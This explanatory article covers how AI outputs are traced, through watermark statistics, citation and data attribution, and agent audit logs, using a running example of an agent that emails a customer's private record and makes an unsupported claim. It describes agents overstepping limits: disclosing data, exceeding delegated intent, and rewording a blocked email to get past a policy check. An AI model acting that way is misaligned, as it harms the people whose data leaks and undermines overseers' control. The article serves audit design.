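# Choosing the right granularity for tracing AI outputs back to sources and actions

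## What can be traced, and in what units

Tracing an AI output means finding out which system produced a text, what sources the text rests on, or what led a system to take an action. These outputs mostly come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models write text one small piece at a time. Many now run as agents, which means they are connected to outside software and can search a database, edit a file or send a message without a person carrying out each step. When such a system writes something false, copies a text or does harm, whoever has to explain how it happened depends on the evidence the system left behind.

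Granularity is the size of the unit that people record, test or blame. A log may hold one line for every email sent, or one line for a whole day's work. A citation may point to a sentence or to a 300-page book. Designers usually set the granularity long before anyone knows what will go wrong.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up customer records, calls an outside service, and writes and sends an email for its operator. A day later the recipient complains that the email disclosed private information. A slightly fuller version of that case raises most of the problems an investigator meets. Suppose a company runs an agent with access to its customer database, a shared folder of documents and an email account. An employee asks it to write a report on last year's product returns and send it to a supplier. The agent queries the database, reads the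 folder, writes several pages and emails them. One complaint is that the report says new packaging cut returns by a third, and nobody can find support for that in the folder. The other is that the email contains, below the report, one customer's full record, including a name, home address and order history that the supplier had no right to see.

### Four questions about one email

The customer record was accurate and the packaging claim did not harm anyone's privacy, so the two complaints need different evidence. Together they raise at least four questions.

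The supplier might want to know which system wrote the report, or whether a machine wrote it at all. A watermark, which is a statistical signal placed in a model's choices of words, can sometimes settle that. Anyone who holds the secret key can test a text for it. A positive result indicates that the text came from a system that used the key, but not whether the packaging claim is true.

An investigator who needs to know which source supports a claim usually relies on a citation, which points from a statement to the passage behind it. Data attribution addresses a separate question, why the model wrote the claim, by estimating which training examples shaped the output. People easily confuse the two, partly because researchers in both fields use the word "attribution". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) therefore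 gives them separate names. A corroborative source supports the content of a statement, regardless of which model wrote it, and can be any document inside or outside the training data. A contributive source must come from the training data, and its contribution is judged by how different the output would have been if the model had never seen it.

In the packaging case, what influenced the model's sentence could easily differ from what supports it. A trade magazine article in the training data might have led the model to write "by a third" although nothing in the folder supports it. Or a memo in the folder might support the sentence word for word, but the model would have written the same thing without opening the memo.

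To explain the disclosed customer record, the company needs to know what the agent did and on whose instruction, which none of the above shows. The evidence for this is an action log, a running list of the agent's operations. Nian and colleagues divide the question into three: what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

Surveys of the field tend to cover the first three questions and leave out the fourth. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts tracing methods by whether they trace an output to a model, part of a model's internal structure, training data, or external data such as a user's input and retrieved documents. None of these categories fits an email that has already been sent, because the thing to explain is an action rather than a passage of text.

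Their other distinction, which applies to all four questions, is between methods that rely on marks placed beforehand and methods that infer an origin afterwards from whatever survives. A month after an incident, a company can still check a claim against its documents, but it can't retroactively watermark the report or log a database query. Pang and colleagues call attribution from marks placed beforehand deterministic, which is too strong for watermarks because detecting one is a statistical test.

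### Units of text and units of action

The smallest unit of text is the token, the piece that a language model produces at each step. According to Anthropic, a token can be a word, part of a word, a character or even a byte, and for its model Claude a token averages about 3.5 characters of English. In an example from the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, GPT-4 splits an eleven-word request for a train ticket to Tokyo into 13 tokens, one for each word, one for the comma and one for the full stop. In the agent's report, "third" might be a single token. A watermark can leave a faint trace in that token, but asking which document supports "third" on its own makes little sense.

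A text span is a continuous stretch of text, from a few tokens to several sentences. For example, "cut returns by a third" is a span. Worledge and colleagues define what needs a source as an input, an output, and the span's start and end positions in the output. They let a span start and end anywhere because one sentence can contain several claims, each with a different source.

A chunk is a numbered block of a source document that a citation can point to. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build chunks from a fixed number of consecutive sentences, so a chunk can be a single sentence, a paragraph or something longer. If the company's software cuts each file in the folder into blocks of four sentences, a footnote in the report might point to block 12 of the returns memo. A document is a whole file, such as the memo, the finished report or one web page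 in the training data. Most existing systems attach sources at the level of the document, the paragraph or the sentence, according to the review of earlier surveys in *PaperTrail* (2026).

Actions need their own units, such as the tool call and the step. A tool call is one request by an agent to outside software, such as querying the database or sending the email. A step is one entry in the agent's run, either a message or a tool call with its result, so the employee's original request counts as a step even though it called no tool. Nian and colleagues represent each step by its type, input, output, time and context, which includes details such as whether anyone approved it. In their view, an audit needs to capture the actions that a policy could be about, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and handoffs between agents, but not every internal state of the model.

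An episode is the whole run, from the employee's request to the sent email, and it can contain facts that no single entry shows. Nian and colleagues imagine that their agent first tried to send a different email, which a policy check blocked, and then changed the text and got a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the database query and the final email cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent got around a safeguard.

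Practical limits often determine the unit. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing where an agent's statements in a long conversation come from, works one turn, or whole message, at a time. It leaves tracing by text span to future work because a finer map of the conversation would have to stay readable and manageable in size.

### The unit recorded, the unit tested and the unit held responsible

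In practice, a single question often involves three units. In a watermark such as the one *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes, the system embeds the signal token by token. One token provides almost no evidence, so the detector scores each token, adds up the scores and tests the total over a passage or a whole document. The party that then has to answer for the text is the system that used the key, or the company operating it.

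Actions can also be traced in units of different sizes. The software records one tool call at a time, but an auditor sometimes has to check a sequence of calls. For example, a company might forbid an agent from sending messages outside the company after reading customer data, unless someone has removed the personal details. An agent that reads the customer database and then emails a supplier without that removal breaks the rule, even though each step is allowed on its own. Nian and colleagues trace responsibility from the component that carried out the action back to whoever started it. In this example, the chain would run from the email tool to the agent to the employee.

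| Question | What gets recorded or marked | What gets tested | Who or what may be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system wrote this text? | Each token | A passage or a whole document | The system that used the key, and its operator |
| Which source supports this claim? | Numbered chunks | One statement against all the chunks it cites | The cited document, or the agent if nothing supports the claim |
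| Which training data shaped it? | Training documents | A text span or a whole output | A document, or the collection it came from |
| What was done, and on whose instruction? | Each tool call | A rule covering several steps | A chain from the tool back to a person |

A single system can also change units partway through. *LMLineage* (2026) runs beside an agent and links each sentence the agent writes to its inputs. It keeps labels on single input sentences, searches each document for the best-matching continuous stretch, and then compares the documents by those stretches.

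Different stages can use different units, but a result for one unit may not hold for another that nobody tested. The report as a whole can test positive for a watermark even if an employee typed in the sentence about packaging afterwards.

### Reading the numbers

A watermark test usually ends in a p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a watermark, the model assumes the text was written without the key. A p-value of 0.01 for the company's report therefore means that one in a hundred texts written without the key would score at least as high.

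A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that there is a 1% chance that the report is free of the watermark, a misreading Wasserstein and Lazar warn against. If an archive holds 10,000 reports by people and 50 by the agent, a test that flags anything with a p-value below 0.01 will flag about 100 of the human reports by chance. If the test also catches 40 of the agent's 50, about 100 of the 140 flagged reports are false alarms, even though the test flags only about 1% of human reports.

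Three standard measures come out of the same figures, and Google defines them in its machine-learning course with the example of a spam filter. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that a test wrongly flags, such as legitimate emails that end up in the spam folder. In the archive it is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved it: 40 out of 140, or 29%. Recall is the share of the real cases that the test caught: 40 out of 50, or 80%. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. To compare methods by a single number, researchers often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

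$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the archive, F1 is 0.42, while the ordinary average of precision and recall is 0.54. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two, so a method can't get a good score by flagging everything.

Precision and recall have slightly different meanings when applied to citations. Wang and colleagues compute precision for one statement at a time, as the share of cited chunks that contain relevant information. Their recall is a judgement about all the cited chunks together: 1 if they fully support the statement, 0.5 if they support part of it and 0 if they don't support it. Suppose the packaging sentence cites four chunks, three of them relevant, and together they support only the part about new packaging. Precision is then 0.75, recall 0.5 and F1 0.6. Worledge and colleagues define recall differently, as the share of a statement's valid sources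 that the system names, and use coverage for the share of statements that have at least one valid source. A report could have perfect coverage and poor recall if every sentence cited one valid source and left out five others. Anyone comparing two published recall figures should check which definition the researchers used.

Testing many passages for a signal raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the investigator suspects that a machine wrote only part of the report, and so tests 100 separate passages, each at the 0.01 level. If people wrote all of it and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a passage must have a p-value of 0.0001 or less to count. That keeps false alarms rare, but a real signal in a short passage must then be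 much stronger to be detected. *TextSeal2* (2026), a recent watermark design, applies this correction when it searches a document for marked passages. If an investigator tests 100 passages and reports only the best one without mentioning the other 99, nobody can interpret the p-value. Wasserstein and Lazar therefore ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored.

### Dilution and fragmentation

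Dilution is the loss of a local signal when it is averaged over a much larger unit. Sander and colleagues use the word for watermarks. When a long human-written report contains a few machine-written paragraphs, the unmarked tokens around them weaken the watermark result for the whole report. Sources can be diluted too. One supporting sentence in a long memo has little effect on how closely the whole memo resembles the claim, so *LMLineage* first looks for the best-matching stretch inside each document.

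Units can also be too small. Fragmentation is the loss of evidence when people cut it into units too small to show anything alone, even if they would together. Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage in which one sentence names a person and the following sentences give the family relationship. A citation to the first sentence identifies the right person but doesn't support the claim. Sander and colleagues use "fragmentation" to mean marked text being scattered across a document. Evidence is then lost if each piece is too short to pass a corrected test.

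Both problems could arise with the disclosed customer record. A one-line summary of the episode, such as "report written and sent", would hide the disclosure. Separate entries for the query and the email would show it, but only if an auditor can tell that they belong to the same episode. An auditor can join the entries later if each has an episode identifier. If the company kept only the summary, nobody can recover the query.

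## Working out which unit a question needs

The first step in choosing a granularity is to list the questions people are likely to ask after an incident, then work out which unit and fields each answer needs. A field is one item in a log entry, such as an email's recipient. The law leaves much of this choice to the designer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

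Zhao's example is a firm that states "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check this, the firm has to specify the version of the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it (and who writes them), and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao's rewritten claim is much narrower but can be tested by an auditor, because it covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a named policy.

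### From question to fields

Suppose someone asks whether a person approved the email to the supplier before the agent sent it. The unit is the tool call that sent the email, plus the approval step. The log needs the recipient, the time of sending, the approver and the time of approval. It also needs to identify exactly what the person approved, usually with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. Without that, no one could tell from the log whether the employee approved only the report and the agent added the customer record afterwards.

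The packaging complaint needs different units. To find which passage supports "cut returns by a third", an investigator has to match a text span in the report to a chunk in the folder. The record of that match needs the span's start and end, the chunk's number and the version of the memo the agent read. A tool call log might show that the agent opened the memo, but not whether any sentence in it supports the figure.

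A third question is whether the agent broke the rule against sending customer data outside the company without removing personal details. The unit is the sequence of steps from the database query to the email, which may be most of the episode. The log has to record what kind of data the query returned, whether a later step removed any personal details, where the email went, and the order of these steps.

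One log of tool calls with the right fields could be enough to answer both the approval question and the customer data question, but it wouldn't help with the packaging claim, however detailed it was.

### What a verdict has to contain

Nian and colleagues separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. For example, even excellent auditing can't establish whether an action was approved if the agent never recorded approvals. Auditability alone is not enough, since a company can keep perfect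 logs and never review them.

They write the result of an audit as a verdict with five slots:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

For the disclosed customer record, a completed verdict might look like this:

| Slot | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | The action | The agent emailed a customer's full record to the supplier |
| $c$ | The context | It had queried the customer database earlier in the episode, and no step removed personal details |
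| $\nu$ | Compliance | The email violated the rule on sending customer data outside the company |
| $r$ | The responsible party or chain | The email tool, the agent, the employee |
| $\sigma$ | The integrity of the record | A signature lets outsiders detect changes to the log |

Any slot can be empty while the others are filled. For example, the company might know exactly what the agent sent and which rule it broke, but not who started the task. Integrity affects the other four slots, because their entries are all in doubt if someone could have edited the log unnoticed. Nian and colleagues argue informally that these five slots are enough, but acknowledge that they have neither proved it nor carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

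### When a log cannot settle the question

An auditor who checks a rule against a log can reach three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log cannot decide. Nian and colleagues state a condition that forces the third result, which they write as $\bot$. Let $\pi$ be a rule, $F_\pi$ the fields needed to check it, and $S_\pi$ the steps whose records could help. Let $\widehat{F}(s;\mathcal{L})$ be the fields about step $s$ that an auditor can recover from the log $\mathcal{L}$. Their Proposition 1 holds that, when $S_\pi$ is not empty,

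$$\text{if some } f \in F_\pi \text{ is missing from } \widehat{F}(s;\mathcal{L}) \text{ for every } s \in S_\pi, \text{ then } \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot.$$

If no relevant record holds a required field, nobody can decide the rule from the log, however many events it contains. This follows from their definition, which says that deciding a rule requires every field in $F_\pi$ to appear somewhere among the relevant records.

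Suppose a company requires a person to approve each external email before an agent sends it. The company's log records the tool name, inputs, output and time of every tool call, but not approvals. An auditor could use the log to list every external email, but not to check whether any of them was approved before it was sent. More entries of the same kind would not help. The log would need to record each approval, either in the email's own entry or in a separate entry that identifies the email.

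The proposition is a little too strong if "required field" means every field the rule mentions. Suppose the rule also limits emails to a list of permitted recipients. If the log shows that the supplier is not on the list, the email broke the rule whether or not anyone approved it. The auditor can therefore find a violation without the approval field, though clearing the agent would still require it.

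Zhao offers a test that avoids this problem. The test is to look for two histories that would leave exactly the same records, one in which the agent followed the rule and one in which it broke the rule. If such a pair exists, no sound method can determine from those records whether the agent complied. In the approval example, an employee reads and approves the email in one history and nobody looks at it in the other, but the log is identical. A designer can run this test on paper before building anything.

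An incomplete log may still be enough to check part of a policy. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) presented an iterative method that reduces a privacy policy even when the system's logs are incomplete.

The test also shows why an empty field is different from a missing one. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent sends an email after a user clicks a confirmation in its chat window. The firm's policy requires an approval on a separate authorization server, and the server's log contains none for that email. If the log is complete for the period, the email broke the policy. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour when it moved its storage. Reporting a violation for that email would be a mistake, because an approval may have existed.

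The evidence needed also depends on the scope of the question. One unapproved email is enough to disprove the claim that a person approved every email in March. Proving the claim requires an approval for each email and evidence that the list of emails is complete. The agent's own log cannot provide evidence of completeness, so Zhao uses the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, as a second record.

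All of this applies to rules that a program can check against fields. "Do not disclose information that could identify a customer" is not such a rule, and Nian and colleagues leave rules like it as an open problem. The company can check whether the agent emailed someone after reading customer data, but that is only a proxy for whether the agent disclosed identifying information.

### Why coarse records cannot be split

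Suppose the company keeps only a daily summary showing 14 external emails, 12 of them approved. It could have computed those totals from individual entries at any time, but it can't recover the entries from the totals, so it can't tell whether the supplier's email was one of the two without approval. There are 91 possible pairs of unapproved emails, and 13 of them include the supplier's.

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) describes the same problem mathematically. Logging is a function from behaviours to logs, and an auditor has to consider every behaviour that would have produced the observed log. If the log records the whole run, only one behaviour is possible. Each detail the log leaves out can add more possible behaviours, and a summary leaves out many details.

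### Should a log always use the finest unit?

This asymmetry is a reason to record the finest unit available and decide later how to use it, though small units can lack the context that gives them meaning. Nian and colleagues observe that a typical trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer how the steps depend on each other.

*Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021) gives an example in which an audit log records every command word for word, but not which accounts each command changed. Bob, who administers a bank's database, adds \$10,000 to each of two accounts he owns. A second command takes a tiny amount from every account to make up the \$20,000. To avoid notice, Bob selects his two accounts by state, age and balance instead of by his social security number. Linking each command to the rows it changed would expose Bob, but splitting the commands into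 smaller operations would not.

Tests on small units are weaker, as they are for watermarks, but a company can record tokens and still test whole paragraphs. It should keep each passage's score, not just a "not detected" label, because several weak scores might add up to a clear result. An investigator should also choose the unit before looking at the data, because trying several sizes and publishing the best result raises the false alarm rate, just as testing many passages does.

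Fine-grained records also take up more storage, expose more private information, and take longer to read. Glavic notes that the full history of a result from a large dataset may be too big for a person to use without a summary. Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields the decision rule needs.

A designer may fairly worry that the list of questions will never be complete, and this is the best argument for erring towards finer units. It is sensible to record the finest unit that any question on the list requires, rather than always the finest unit available, to keep the identifiers that link entries, and to add detail for actions that nobody can undo. The company can summarise surplus entries later.

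### Where a value came from and why it appeared

Database researchers faced a version of this choice long before language models. They call the record of where data came from and how it was produced "provenance". *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds. Where-provenance is the location in the source database from which a value was extracted. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the result exists.

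*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference between where-provenance and why-provenance with a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and number of every agency that offers a boat tour, and one result is HarborCruz, 831-3000. The where-provenance of the number is the phone cell in HarborCruz's row of the agency table. The why-provenance of the result is that whole row together with the row for HarborCruz's boat tour to Monterey. The number isn't copied from the tour row, but the query would not return it without that row.

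The disclosed home address is a similar case. Its where-provenance is one cell in the customer table, which is enough to tell the company whom to notify. To prevent a repeat, the company also needs to know why the query selected that customer, and the reason might be a row in the returns table that contributed no text to the email. The cell is the finer unit, but it lacks information that the rows hold. The rule that fine records can be summed helps only when the coarse record is a summary of the fine one.

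Cheney and colleagues also describe how-provenance, which contains why-provenance. It records each way of deriving a result as a term in a polynomial. In $t_1^2 + t_1 t_3$, for example, one derivation uses row $t_1$ twice, and the other combines $t_1$ with $t_3$. Ignoring the repetition leaves the sets $\{t_1\}$ and $\{t_1, t_3\}$, which are the why-provenance. The sets don't determine the polynomial, because $t_1 + t_1 t_3$ gives the same ones.

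Finer-grained answers can also depend more on incidental design choices. Two queries that always return the same results can have different where-provenance, for example if one copies the agency's name from the agency table and the other copies it from the tour table. Replacing a query with an equivalent one does not change the smallest sets of rows sufficient for a result.

These definitions work because a query is an exact formula. They can cover the agent's database query, but no comparable formula describes how a language model turned a folder of documents into a sentence about packaging.

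### Who can fairly be held responsible

An audit can establish that an email broke a rule without settling who deserves the blame. People usually blame someone for what that person knew about and could have prevented, and Zhao stresses that a recorded approval does not show what the approver understood. Who deserves the blame can also depend on the unit being traced.

The case for judging single actions is that there is a definite answer to whether the agent sent the email and whether a rule allowed it. Some actions also matter far more than others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls for stricter safeguards on liability and authority for irreversible tasks, such as sending an external email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting it. But if someone must answer for every action, a company may make an employee approve each one. Zhao warns that this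 may invite automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. An employee who clicks "approve" 200 times a day has formally authorised the disclosure, but had little chance of noticing it. Zhao prefers that a person approve a limited batch, such as several named documents for one recipient.

Judging the whole episode comes closer to what people delegate. The employee asked for a report and did not choose the database query. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that stays within its technical permissions but exceeds what the organisation meant to delegate. An auditor can see that only by comparing the run with its purpose. But an episode is not a person or an organisation that can be held responsible, so blame for all of it tends to fall on whoever started it, here an employee who made a harmless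 request.

The remaining option is to follow the chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log shows only the second agent's call, investigators would miss the first agent and the add-on. Tomašev and colleagues worry that in long chains each agent will pass on instructions without questioning them, so that small misunderstandings spread. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, which gives it temporary authority to act. An agent can therefore still have an owner after its authority expires.

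A chain of delegation can divide blame among so many parties that nobody is held responsible. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for commerce between agents, tries to avoid this by having both sides sign a new obligation each time an agent passes on part of a task. The delegating agent is then responsible for its own work, its choice of delegate, and the terms of the delegation. When there is no single chain because several components produced the harm together, Nian and colleagues instead use a network of who influenced whom.

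For people and organisations, the chain seems the fairest unit, provided that each party answers only for its own decision. In the running example, the employee decided to request a report. Whoever gave the agent access to full customer records and let it email any address made a more consequential decision, probably weeks earlier. No log of the episode would contain that decision, so the company also needs a record of who set the agent's permissions, and when.

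## How much text a watermark needs before it can be detected

A watermark can help the supplier identify which system wrote the report, but only if there is enough text to test. How much text a detector needs depends mainly on how strongly the watermark steers the choice of each token and how much choice the model would have without it.

### The green-list method

*Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (Cao, 2025) describes a widely used method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Before each new token, the software feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a pseudo-random function, which divides the vocabulary into a green list, typically half of all tokens, and a red list. The same input always produces the same split, but the split looks random to anyone without the key. The software then adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green token, and the model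 picks a token as usual. If "third" and "quarter" are about equally likely and only "third" is green, the model will probably write "third".

The detector does not need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, a text of $T$ tokens written without the key should contain about $\gamma T$ green ones. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count $G$ is above that:

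$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 65% of the tokens in a marked text turn out to be green. Then

$$z = \frac{0.65T - 0.5T}{0.5\sqrt{T}} = 0.3\sqrt{T}$$

At 25 tokens, about one sentence, z is 1.5, and roughly 7% of unmarked texts would score at least as high. At 200 tokens, z is 4.2. A common threshold is 4, which about one in 30,000 unmarked texts would reach. This text reaches it at about 178 tokens, a paragraph of around 100 words at Anthropic's average of 3.5 characters per token.

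These are averages, so about half of marked texts with 178 tokens would fall short of the threshold. Detecting 95% of marked texts would take about 345 tokens, if the tokens are independent. An investigator who can accept a false positive rate of 1% needs a z-score of only 2.33. The average marked text then passes at about 60 tokens, and 95% of marked texts pass at about 170.

The 65% is only an illustration. The real share depends on the size of the bonus and on the text, and it falls for code and factual writing. Small changes in it matter a great deal:

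| Share of green tokens | z-score | Tokens needed for an average z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $0.5\sqrt{T}$ | 64 |
| 65% | $0.3\sqrt{T}$ | 178 |
| 60% | $0.2\sqrt{T}$ | 400 |
| 55% | $0.1\sqrt{T}$ | 1,600 |

Halving the signal per token quadruples the text needed. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) derives the same inverse-square rule for detectors that look for AI writing without a watermark, and notes that adjusting the threshold cannot compensate for a small signal per token.

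Real texts follow the square-root rule fairly well. *TANGO* (2026) tests a watermark that marks pairs of tokens in text from diffusion language models, which fill in the gaps of a text instead of writing from left to right. The rule predicted that the average score across 200 texts would reach 4 after about 69 scored pairs, but it took about 78. The signal was weaker near the start of a text than over the whole text, so the rule slightly overestimated the scores of short texts.

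### Gumbel-max sampling and SynthID-Text

The green-list bonus changes the model's probabilities, which can slightly lower the quality of the writing. Gumbel-max sampling, which Aaronson and Kirchner introduced in 2023, keeps the probabilities and replaces only the random draw. Sander and colleagues built their TextSeal watermark on it. For every candidate token $v$, a pseudo-random function turns the key and the last few tokens into a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives $v$ a probability of $p_v$, the system writes the token

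$$x_t = \arg\max_v R_v^{1/p_v}$$

Suppose the model gives "third" a probability of 0.6 and "quarter" 0.4, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. The results are $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.31$ and $0.7^{1/0.4} \approx 0.41$, so the system writes "quarter", which has the larger result. With a different key it might have written "third", and across all possible keys it would do so 60% of the time, matching the model's probability.

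The chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, and the detector looks for this. It recomputes the number $R_t$ for each token in the text and adds up

$$S_T = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln(1-R_t)$$

Without the watermark, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each term then averages 1, and the total follows a known curve, the gamma distribution with shape $T$. The p-value for a score $s$ is therefore

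$$p = \frac{\Gamma(T,s)}{\Gamma(T)}$$

where $\Gamma(T,s)$ is the upper incomplete gamma function. The green-list z-score relies on an approximation that is poor for short texts, but this formula gives an exact false positive rate at any length. It does assume that the terms are independent. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of a token and the words before it only once, which makes a text full of stock phrases shorter, as evidence, than it looks. When they tested a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, the share of false positives never exceeded the rate they had set.

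Some detectors produce more false positives than they should. *VOW* (2026) reports that SelfHash, a variant of the green-list method, produced 136 at a setting that should have produced about 10.

A drawback of Gumbel-max is that the same prompt and key always produce the same text. TextSeal restores some variety by switching at random between two keys, but this weakens the signal because the detector can't identify which key produced each token. By Sander and colleagues' formulas, an even split between the keys doubles the text needed for detection. Their default, which uses the second key for one token in ten, requires about 22% more text than a single key.

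SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the system draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and gives each a pseudo-random value based on the key and the preceding tokens. The candidates then compete in rounds, and the one with the higher value advances. More rounds strengthen the key's influence. The detector recomputes the values for the tokens in a text and averages them. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would carry a watermark based on the same approach.

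### Why predictable text carries little signal

A watermark works by influencing the model's choice of words, so it can do little when the model has no real choice. Android Authority reports an example from Anthropic in which a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached the word *Principia*. The only correct next word is *Mathematica*, so no watermark key can change it without introducing a mistake.

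The usual measure of how much choice a model has is entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. For Gumbel-max, Sander and colleagues give a lower bound: the watermark raises a text's average score by at least $\pi^2/6 - 1$, or about 0.64, times the text's entropy, which they calculate as

$$H = \sum_{t} p_t \ln\frac{1}{p_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. A token with a probability of 1 scores 1 on average, the same as a token in unmarked text. A token with a probability of one half averages 1.5, and one with a probability of one quarter averages 2.08.

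Watermarks can be hard to detect in computer code. Nemecek and colleagues had two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, solve 364 programming problems with and without SynthID-Text. Each pair of answers used the same random seed, and in 25% to 31% of pairs the two programs were identical, character for character. Given one watermarked and one unwatermarked program, the detector would score the watermarked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

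The customer record in the agent's email has the same problem. When a model copies a name, address and order history from a database result, one token has nearly all the probability at each step. The disclosed record would therefore carry almost no watermark, even if the agent had written every word of the email.

A detector can recover some of the loss by giving more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible options. This requires running a language model over the text to estimate the entropy at each position. In Sander and colleagues' test, the median p-value was about 1 in 60,000 without weighting. It improved to about 1 in 1.6 million when a small model supplied the weights, and to about 1 in 160 million with the full model that wrote the text. The amount of text needed therefore depends partly on the detector.

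### Detection rates at different lengths

Published results vary widely. For prose, Nemecek and colleagues asked the same two models 500 open-ended questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, their detector caught 39% of watermarked texts at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. They used the public version of SynthID-Text with a simple averaging detector. The systems that Google and Anthropic run may do better or worse, but nobody outside those companies can currently check.

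*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. Its detector identified about half of marked texts at 100 tokens. *VOW* had the best results at this length, detecting 94% of marked texts with a nominal false positive rate of one in 100,000.

TextSeal detected 63.3% of watermarked answers in five languages, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detection rate ranged from 51% in Japanese and 54% in English to 83% in Arabic, and Sander and colleagues suggest that differences in entropy explain this. The answers averaged about 150 tokens. The watermark also covered the model's reasoning, which averaged 240 tokens, but they don't say whether the detector scored that too. If it did, the 63.3% applies to much longer texts than the answers alone.

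| Watermark | False positive rate | Length in tokens | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WoE Wrote It?* | 1% | 50 | 25–33% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | 1% | 100 | 49–54% |
| SynthID-Text, tested by Nemecek and colleagues | 1% | 200 | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, tested by Nemecek and colleagues | 1% | 400 | 56–59% |
| TextSeal, tested by Sander and colleagues | 0.1% | about 150 (answers only) | 63% |
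| *VOW* | 0.001% | 100 | 94% |
| *VOW* | 0.001% | 200 | 99% |

The table can't be used to rank the watermarks, because the researchers used different models, prompts and detectors. The results probably also differ partly because some watermarks distort the text more than others. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) compared several watermarks at lengths from 100 to 300 tokens. Those with the strongest signal were almost perfectly detectable at 100 tokens, while detection of those that change the text least depended much more on length. A company that refuses any loss of quality may therefore be unable to trace short texts.

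Editing also raises the length needed. *DHMark* (2026) describes a watermark that anyone can check with a public key. At 500 tokens the detector recognised every unedited text, but only 80% of texts after random deletions. At 1,000 tokens it recognised 99.6% on average across all conditions, edited and unedited.

### Marking sentences or embedding an identifier

Token-level watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing because it replaces the tokens that carry the signal. Semantic watermarks put the signal in the meaning. In one design, the system redrafts each sentence until its meaning falls in a region selected using the key. A reworded sentence often stays in the same region. Cao notes that such methods need special decoding. Sander and colleagues left them out of their comparison because these methods require extra models, which makes them harder to deploy.

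Sentence-level watermarks also yield fewer observations. If the key favours half of all possible meanings, a human-written sentence has a one in two chance of having a favoured meaning. The probability that sixteen in a row would do so by chance is about 1 in 65,000. Sixteen marked sentences are therefore strong evidence, but they take 320 tokens at 20 tokens per sentence, and every sentence has to keep its mark. If the key favours only a quarter of meanings, eight sentences give the same evidence, but the system has to draft about four versions of each sentence instead of two.

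Other watermarks carry an identifier, such as a model version or an account number. Nemecek and colleagues explain that the identifier determines which key or which division of the vocabulary the system uses. The detector has to work out which of many possible identifiers is present, and each one it checks adds another chance of a false match. A 24-bit identifier has about 16.8 million possible values. If the detector tried each one, keeping the overall false positive rate at 1% would require a z-score of about 6.1 instead of 2.33. In the example with 65% green tokens, this would raise the average text needed from 60 tokens to about 410.

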